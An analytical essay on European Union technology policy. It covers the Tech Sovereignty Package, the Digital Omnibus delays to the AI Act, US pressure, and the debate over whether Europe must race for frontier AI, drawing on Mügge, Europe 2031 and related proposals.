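The Commission opens by saying that the EU must "reclaim its place in the global race for geoeconomic power". It calls for a shift from "a reactive focus on resilience" to an "assertive and proactive approach", which goes further than securing a workable substitute in case a supplier withdraws. It wants to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €100 billion for cloud, AI and "gigafactories" (very large computing sites for AI), and €2 billion over seven years for open source. These are mostly targets for mobilising investment, not sums in a public budget, but their proportions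 suggest that open source is a low priority compared with data centres, cloud and AI.

The Commission promises that the new data centres will be sustainable and plans a rating scheme to curb greenwashing. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* asks the more basic question of whether the gigafactories serve a distinct European approach or are an expensive contribution to a course that a few dominant companies have set. The gigafactories commit Europe to particular uses of energy, water and land for years. Tech Policy Press' *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty?* similarly complains that the urgency in Brussels buries debate over what technology Europe should develop, who should develop it and for what purposes.

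People outside Europe get more attention in the package than Mügge found in the earlier documents. The European Commission promises "mutually beneficial technology partnerships" and says that digital investment abroad should meet partner countries' interests, but it will favour the projects that contribute most to the EU's own security and competitiveness. The EU's digital alliance with Latin America and the Caribbean, launched in March 2023, predates the package, and the Commission describes it as promoting human rights, inclusion and sustainability. To address the problems in Mügge's examples, such partnerships would have to change who does the degrading work or suffers the environmental damage, and a statement of aims cannot show whether they do.

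### Independence on paper

Even by the jurisdictional standard, the cloud proposal may achieve less than its language suggests. Warso and Irion judged it more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European alternatives grow. By their account, about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at the lowest assurance level, effectively outside the proposal's criteria for assessing risk. The next level would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the big American providers. The assessment also excludes hardware, although Europe depends heavily on foreign AI chips.

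Küsters, Eckhardt and Kullas took a more favourable view in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, calling the package the Commission's most coherent attempt so far to deal with technological dependence. But they warned that if Europe wins by excluding competitors, it will only have postponed its problems.

The text may still change. In November 2026 members of the European Parliament said that the law should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry compete globally, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service reported that several European organisations supported the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory. This dispute is about who may sell to Europeans and hardly addresses citizens' control over what they are sold.

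National governments have shown a similar emphasis. Verfassungsblog (2025) criticised the Berlin Declaration, a 2025 statement on digital sovereignty, for invoking democratic values without concrete commitments to act on them.

### Does protecting citizens require independence first?

A defender of the package could reply that Mügge presents a false choice between other powers and large companies. In *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, Sevenard and Cook (2026) distinguished between governing a technology and controlling the capabilities that make it powerful, and argued that Europe's place will depend on the gap between the two. On this view, European infrastructure has to come first, because a government can guarantee its citizens little if another government can switch off the service.

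Independence has to come first for some harms but not for others. No European rule could have kept Anthropic's models running after the American order, and a European law cannot reliably stop a foreign court from demanding data from a company under that court's authority. But the EU can require an American company to provide a fair hiring tool as long as the company wants European customers. *Understanding Digital Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also expects the trade-offs to vary between fields, and considers full self-sufficiency neither feasible nor desirable.

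Some policies could serve both goals. *A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare* proposes long-term EU funding for small, open models, and shared computing that universities, small firms and public bodies could use without depending on foreign platforms. This would make hospitals independent of both foreign suppliers and large companies. The drawback is that small models are less capable. They may be enough for many hospital tasks, but they could not have replaced Mythos 5 for the organisations that lost access to it.

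Another way to ease the conflict is to attach conditions to public money. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) argued in *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy* that EU policy should give more weight to society's interests because the public already subsidises the AI industry, for example through tax breaks. By that reasoning, a company that accepts help to build a European data centre owes the public something in return, perhaps limits on how it uses people's data.

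The philosophical article *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the use of "digital sovereignty" for any attempt to assert control over technology, and proposes reserving the term for legitimate control. By that definition, European ownership of a cloud service would not be enough to make Europe sovereign over it. This standard also differs from Mügge's, because voters could legitimately choose a government that favours European companies and still have little control over the technology those companies sell them.

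The conflict is sharpest where the EU postpones rules that protect citizens until its industry has caught up. Mügge's research on banks suggests this delay is risky, because successful European AI companies would have the same reason as large banks to shape the rules they compete under.

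## Europe's turn to competitiveness and the case against an AI race

In February 2025 the European Commission shelved the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on who is at fault and who must pay when an AI system harms someone. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, announced that the codes of practice under the AI Act would mostly "help and support" AI companies. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had already stalled. Eleven months earlier, the EU had been boasting of its power as a regulator. In *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, Mügge and Saari (2025) asked whether the EU was adapting its rules to new circumstances or capitulating to Donald Trump's administration.

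They noted that officials had reason to deny that American pressure had influenced them, whether or not it had, because admitting it would damage the EU's claim to make its own rules. Official explanations are therefore weak evidence of whether the pressure worked. They thought neither description fitted the directive itself well. Even supporters of strict rules had grown tired after finding that ambitious laws were easier to write than to enforce with limited resources, and the Commission could not gather enough support to continue. They called this "a sign of dissensus, not consensus".

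Mügge and Saari suggested that looser rules could even be part of a plan for European independence. Concessions that looked like favours to American companies might really be meant to draw European companies into an industrial policy. At the Paris AI summit that month, US Vice President JD Vance had attacked "onerous international rules", and Washington's hostility convinced many in Brussels that relying on American technology was dangerous. Trump might, for example, forbid security updates for European Windows computers until Brussels gave in. European industrial companies pledged €150 billion for AI at the summit, while technology executives discussed simpler rules with heads of state.

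They saw three forces at work. Advocates of market competitiveness wanted deregulation and a deeper single market, assuming that companies succeed by beating others on price or quality. Advocates of digital sovereignty wanted governments to build up European industry, for instance through "buy European" clauses in public purchasing. Institutional inertia weakened both camps, because the member states had deliberately built the EU without a forceful executive.

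### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included a bill to amend the AI Act. The Commission wanted the duties for high-risk uses to start only once technical standards and guidance were ready, with a delay of at most 16 months. According to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026), Parliament and the Council accepted a delay but insisted on fixed dates so that the Commission could not decide when the duties would begin. In their negotiating positions, both also rejected looser conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect bias and added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

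The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied, as Perugini, in *Europe's regulatory double bind*, recounts. The main dates are now:

| AI Act rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
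| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products under EU safety law | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Until December 2027, a bank can score loan applicants without the risk management and human oversight that the AI Act will require, although other laws still apply.

US officials have put pressure on the EU over its digital rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in those rules. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, for "90 percent of issues" in transatlantic cooperation on AI. But Lutnick spoke five days after the Commission's proposal, according to Perugini's references, and Helberg spoke the following April, so their statements cannot explain it. Earlier pressure may have contributed, as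 may lobbying. Fudan University notes that industry had a large majority at the five "reality check" meetings the Commission held on the Omnibus.

The domestic causes are at least as well documented. European leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, before Trump took office, and the digital proposal was the seventh of ten simplification packages. The standards meant to help companies comply were due in April 2025, but the EU had not officially listed any of them by June 2026. To that extent, the delay came from the inertia Mügge and Saari had described rather than a decision to deregulate.

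The EU kept the original dates for the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers, and postponed duties that also burden European banks, employers and manufacturers. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the law Helberg had complained about. Trump responded by announcing a trade investigation that can lead to tariffs. Mügge and Saari had written that the next test would be whether Europe weakened its policies if the White House punished governments for fining American technology companies. In this case Europe did not weaken them, at least at first.

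Capitulation is therefore a poor description of Europe's whole turn to competitiveness, though American pressure may have lengthened the delay or made it easier to agree on. Perugini concluded that public sources are not enough to determine how much that pressure mattered. He thinks the EU loses control either way, because it gives up influence over AI if it postpones its rules and faces trade retaliation if it enforces them.

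### From innovation to welfare

Much of the domestic push came from a September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. Draghi proposed raising public and private investment by €800 billion a year, according to the AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment*. The Commission followed in early 2025 with its Competitiveness Compass, a strategy in which it blamed two decades of economic decline relative to other major economies on "a lack of innovation".

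Mügge (2025), in *AI & Innovation*, examined the reasoning behind this diagnosis. According to this reasoning, AI innovation raises productivity, higher productivity brings growth and competitiveness, and these increase welfare. He found the argument sensible on its face but thought each step hid a shortcut.

How much AI innovation raises productivity depends on the kind of AI. The term covers facial recognition, advertising software, chatbots and robots, which have little in common economically. Mügge expected generative AI to transform some industries, perhaps insurance, but to have a "much more modest" effect on many others. He had higher hopes for robotics in manufacturing. He argued that many of the most productive systems do not need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars, so Europe's investment gap with the United States and China partly reflects spending that will do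 little for the wider economy.

Innovation can also be profitable without making anyone more productive. Meta's share price rose when it promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and Mügge attributed the rise to investors' hopes for better-targeted advertising. Some advertising informs people, but much of it creates wants they did not have. Similarly, an algorithm that squeezes sellers on Amazon's marketplace moves money from small businesses to a large one.

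Growth can rise without making people better off. Americans spent more than $80 billion on diabetes drugs in 2023, and all of it counted towards GDP, the total value of what an economy produces. Mügge asked whether a healthier country that did not need the drugs would really be poorer. Long working hours also raise GDP, because people who work them have to pay others to mind their children or deliver their food. Germans work about 25% fewer hours than Americans, but GDP does not count their extra free time. A city that builds good bike paths may even reduce GDP, since residents buy fewer cars, although they travel just as well for less money.

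These examples recall Mügge's research on economic statistics and show that GDP is a poor measure of welfare. But Europe still has reason to worry about growth, because governments pay for pensions, hospitals and weapons by taxing the income and spending that GDP records, and even a healthier or more leisurely society has to pay for them. Mügge concluded only that lower headline figures were acceptable if Europe got "the growth that is worth wanting".

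Mügge argued that rising tariffs had weakened the old idea of a world market in which the cheapest producer wins. If European cars cost somewhat more because the workers who build them earn a fair wage, Europe can accept that. This argument works better for cars than for AI, because Europe buys many of its chips and AI services abroad and has to earn the money for them. A tariff on cars doesn't reduce that bill.

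### Which AI Europe should support

Mügge wanted public money to go to AI with clear social benefits, such as saving energy in factories, aiding scientific research or predicting extreme weather. Governments could support such AI through research grants, public purchasing and digital infrastructure, and ignore other AI, however lucrative. He argued that this would not mean picking winners, because governments would choose purposes rather than companies.

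Officials would still have to judge which purposes are worth supporting, and general-purpose models make that harder. The same model can help a chemist and an advertiser, so a government that pays to develop it supports both. The proposal is easier to apply to particular uses, because a research agency can fund the chemist and turn down the advertiser.

Mügge also agreed with Draghi and the Commission that Europe should reduce dangerous dependencies. He judged how dangerous a dependency was by what would happen if the service disappeared. Nobody would suffer much if the game Candy Crush vanished from iPhones, but thousands of companies and millions of citizens would be exposed if Microsoft withheld security patches for Teams, its meeting and messaging software. He thought alternatives of the kind EuroStack's supporters propose were essential for such critical systems.

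Mügge's reasons differ from those of some EuroStack supporters. Caffarra wants European companies to win a larger share of European demand across all layers of technology, and says her motive is growth and "value capture", not democracy or European values. She expects private companies to lead because she considers the EU too slow and fragmented. Mügge's argument makes a stronger case for a European alternative to Microsoft Teams than for a European Candy Crush, even if the game would make more money. Both Mügge and Caffarra reject the idea that Europe is in a race it has to win.

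### The case for catching up

The most forceful reply to this view is *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues, June 2026), a partly fictional story of European decline. Juijn and colleagues expect AI to match or exceed the impact of the industrial revolution within years instead of decades, and they consider Europe's response ten to a hundred times too small. By their figures, Europe controls 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 80%.

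In the story, Germany and France propose requiring European AI for critical public services in 2027. When hackers obtain a powerful open model, the organisations that have already switched have weaker defences and pay ransoms. In 2029 the United States rations its best AI by country, halving most of Europe's allocation from American cloud companies. Foreign firms with better AI then outcompete European ones, unemployment rises, and the tax base shrinks as welfare costs grow. A European government that wanted shorter working hours or better public services could no longer afford them.

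The scenario raises problems for Mügge's own goals. He accepted that critical systems need European alternatives, but a weaker alternative could make a hospital less safe. He also wanted technology to serve society, and a society that loses its income has fewer choices about how to use technology. The scenario recommends that Europe gain leverage by making itself indispensable to others, including through joint action with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, so that nobody can cut it off without serious harm to themselves.

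In September a group of economists, politicians and computer scientists published a more detailed plan, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). Its senior council included the economists Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager. The group considers it crucial for Europe to have guaranteed access to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. It focuses on securing access to foreign models because developing a successful European one would be extremely expensive.

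The plan would raise Europe's share of global AI data centre capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. It would also use chipmakers' worldwide dependence on machines from the Dutch company ASML as leverage. Monika Schnitzer, who convened the group, said the plan would require 45 gigawatts of additional power and about €1.3 trillion of investment, more than European companies could provide alone, according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). This investment is over six times the €200 billion the Commission hopes to mobilise for data centres by 2036.

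The *Europe 2031* team had also recommended greatly expanding computing capacity, partly in partnership with American companies. In *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, a debate moderated by Jahangir (2026), Maximilian Negele, who worked on the scenario, argued for this on the grounds that if much of the world's AI runs in European data centres, Europe could threaten to shut them down when Washington restricts access to models. Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, replied that a 15% share would add as much electricity demand as all of Germany had in 2024. Schnitzer's figure of 45 gigawatts implies a similar scale, about 394 terawatt-hours a year if the capacity runs around the clock. Kaltheuner also doubted that Washington would honour its guarantees, because it had already made decisions that harmed its own economy.

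Supporters of the plan can point to the American order against Anthropic, which came within days of the scenario's publication and about three years earlier than anything like it in the scenario. But the cut-off was temporary, and Europe would have needed far longer to build the extra data centres. The episode shows that a cut-off is a real danger, though it is weaker evidence on whether 15% of global capacity is the right protection.

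The strategy also leaves Mügge's main questions open. The group excluded how AI's gains are distributed, how AI affects the environment and how to keep AI development human-centric, though it stressed that these questions were important and urgent. A government that followed every recommendation would still have to decide what to use the computing capacity for.

### How much the frontier matters

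Neither side expects Europe to build the world's best language model. They disagree about how much Europe loses if it relies on weaker models or has no guaranteed access to the best ones. Kaltheuner listed the assumptions behind *Europe 2031*: models keep improving with size, rivals cannot catch up with the leader, most of the economic value comes from frontier models, the best models are worth their extra cost, and all of this happens within a few years. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, she wrote that Europe can err by ignoring a real danger or by committing itself to countering one that turns out not to exist, and that the scenario covers only the first mistake.

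Mügge's 2025 essay rests on a different assumption, and part of it has held up poorly. He described generative AI as a tool for processing data and producing routine text, but by late 2026 AI agents could carry out long software tasks on their own, and use of AI was very widespread. His view that productive AI seldom needs enormous data centres is harder to defend when the same general-purpose models write software, assist scientists and search for security flaws. More than 100 experts consulted by the EU's AI Office regarded other models as an imperfect substitute for frontier ones, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*.

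His expectation of modest effects for many industries has held up better, since economists still dispute how much AI has raised measured productivity. This could change quickly once companies have reorganised their work around AI, which takes time. Adoption in Europe also started from a low level, with only 13.5% of EU businesses using AI, according to the Commission's October 2025 adoption strategy. Weak productivity figures also give Mügge's view only limited support, because they derive from GDP, which can miss real improvements, as his bike path example shows.

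Europe is already earning money from AI without leading in models. In The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), the columnist Soumaya Keynes noted that only one of the 64 top language models was European, but that the boom was visible in European data. In September 2026 Dutch machinery output was 43% higher than a year before, helped by ASML's success. This supports Mügge's claim that prosperity does not require leading the race. It also complicates his criticism of investment in giant data centres, because that investment pays for many of ASML's machines. This evidence covers only what Europe earns by supplying the AI industry and does not measure what European offices and factories gain by using AI.

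Access to the best model may matter more for security than for ordinary users. An insurer can still process claims with last year's model, though it may lose business if rivals have a much better one. But a network operator may fail completely against an attacker whose model is a year newer. So the case for frontier access is strongest in the critical systems Mügge himself wanted to protect. A European alternative to Teams would protect users from an American decision to withhold patches, but its makers might still need an American model to find flaws in the software.

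This leaves room for a policy between his and that of *Europe 2031*. Europe could seek guaranteed access to frontier models for cyber defence and use cheaper models for much else, which would require far less capacity than running the whole economy on frontier models. Bruegel's *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) likewise recommends adopting the world's best AI and regulating it soundly, instead of concentrating on development. Kaltheuner warned, however, that adoption can deepen dependence. The Swedish start-up Lovable, for example, builds on Anthropic's models and runs mainly on Google's cloud, but its suppliers want to enter the same market.

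Commission President Ursula von der Leyen moved some way towards this position in September 2026, when she said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it. This was a major shift from a year earlier, when she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*). In the same article, Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, cautioned that Europe still needs enough expertise in models and hardware to keep any advantage in applying them. Mügge, who sits on NAVIGATOR's external advisory board, has also discussed on its podcast whether the EU can shape AI without controlling much of the technology behind it.

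The language of an AI race has persisted since von der Leyen's speech. On 30 November the EU's special envoy for AI industrial strategy said that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China. According to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), his recommendations to the Commission were simpler rules, faster certification and more investment.
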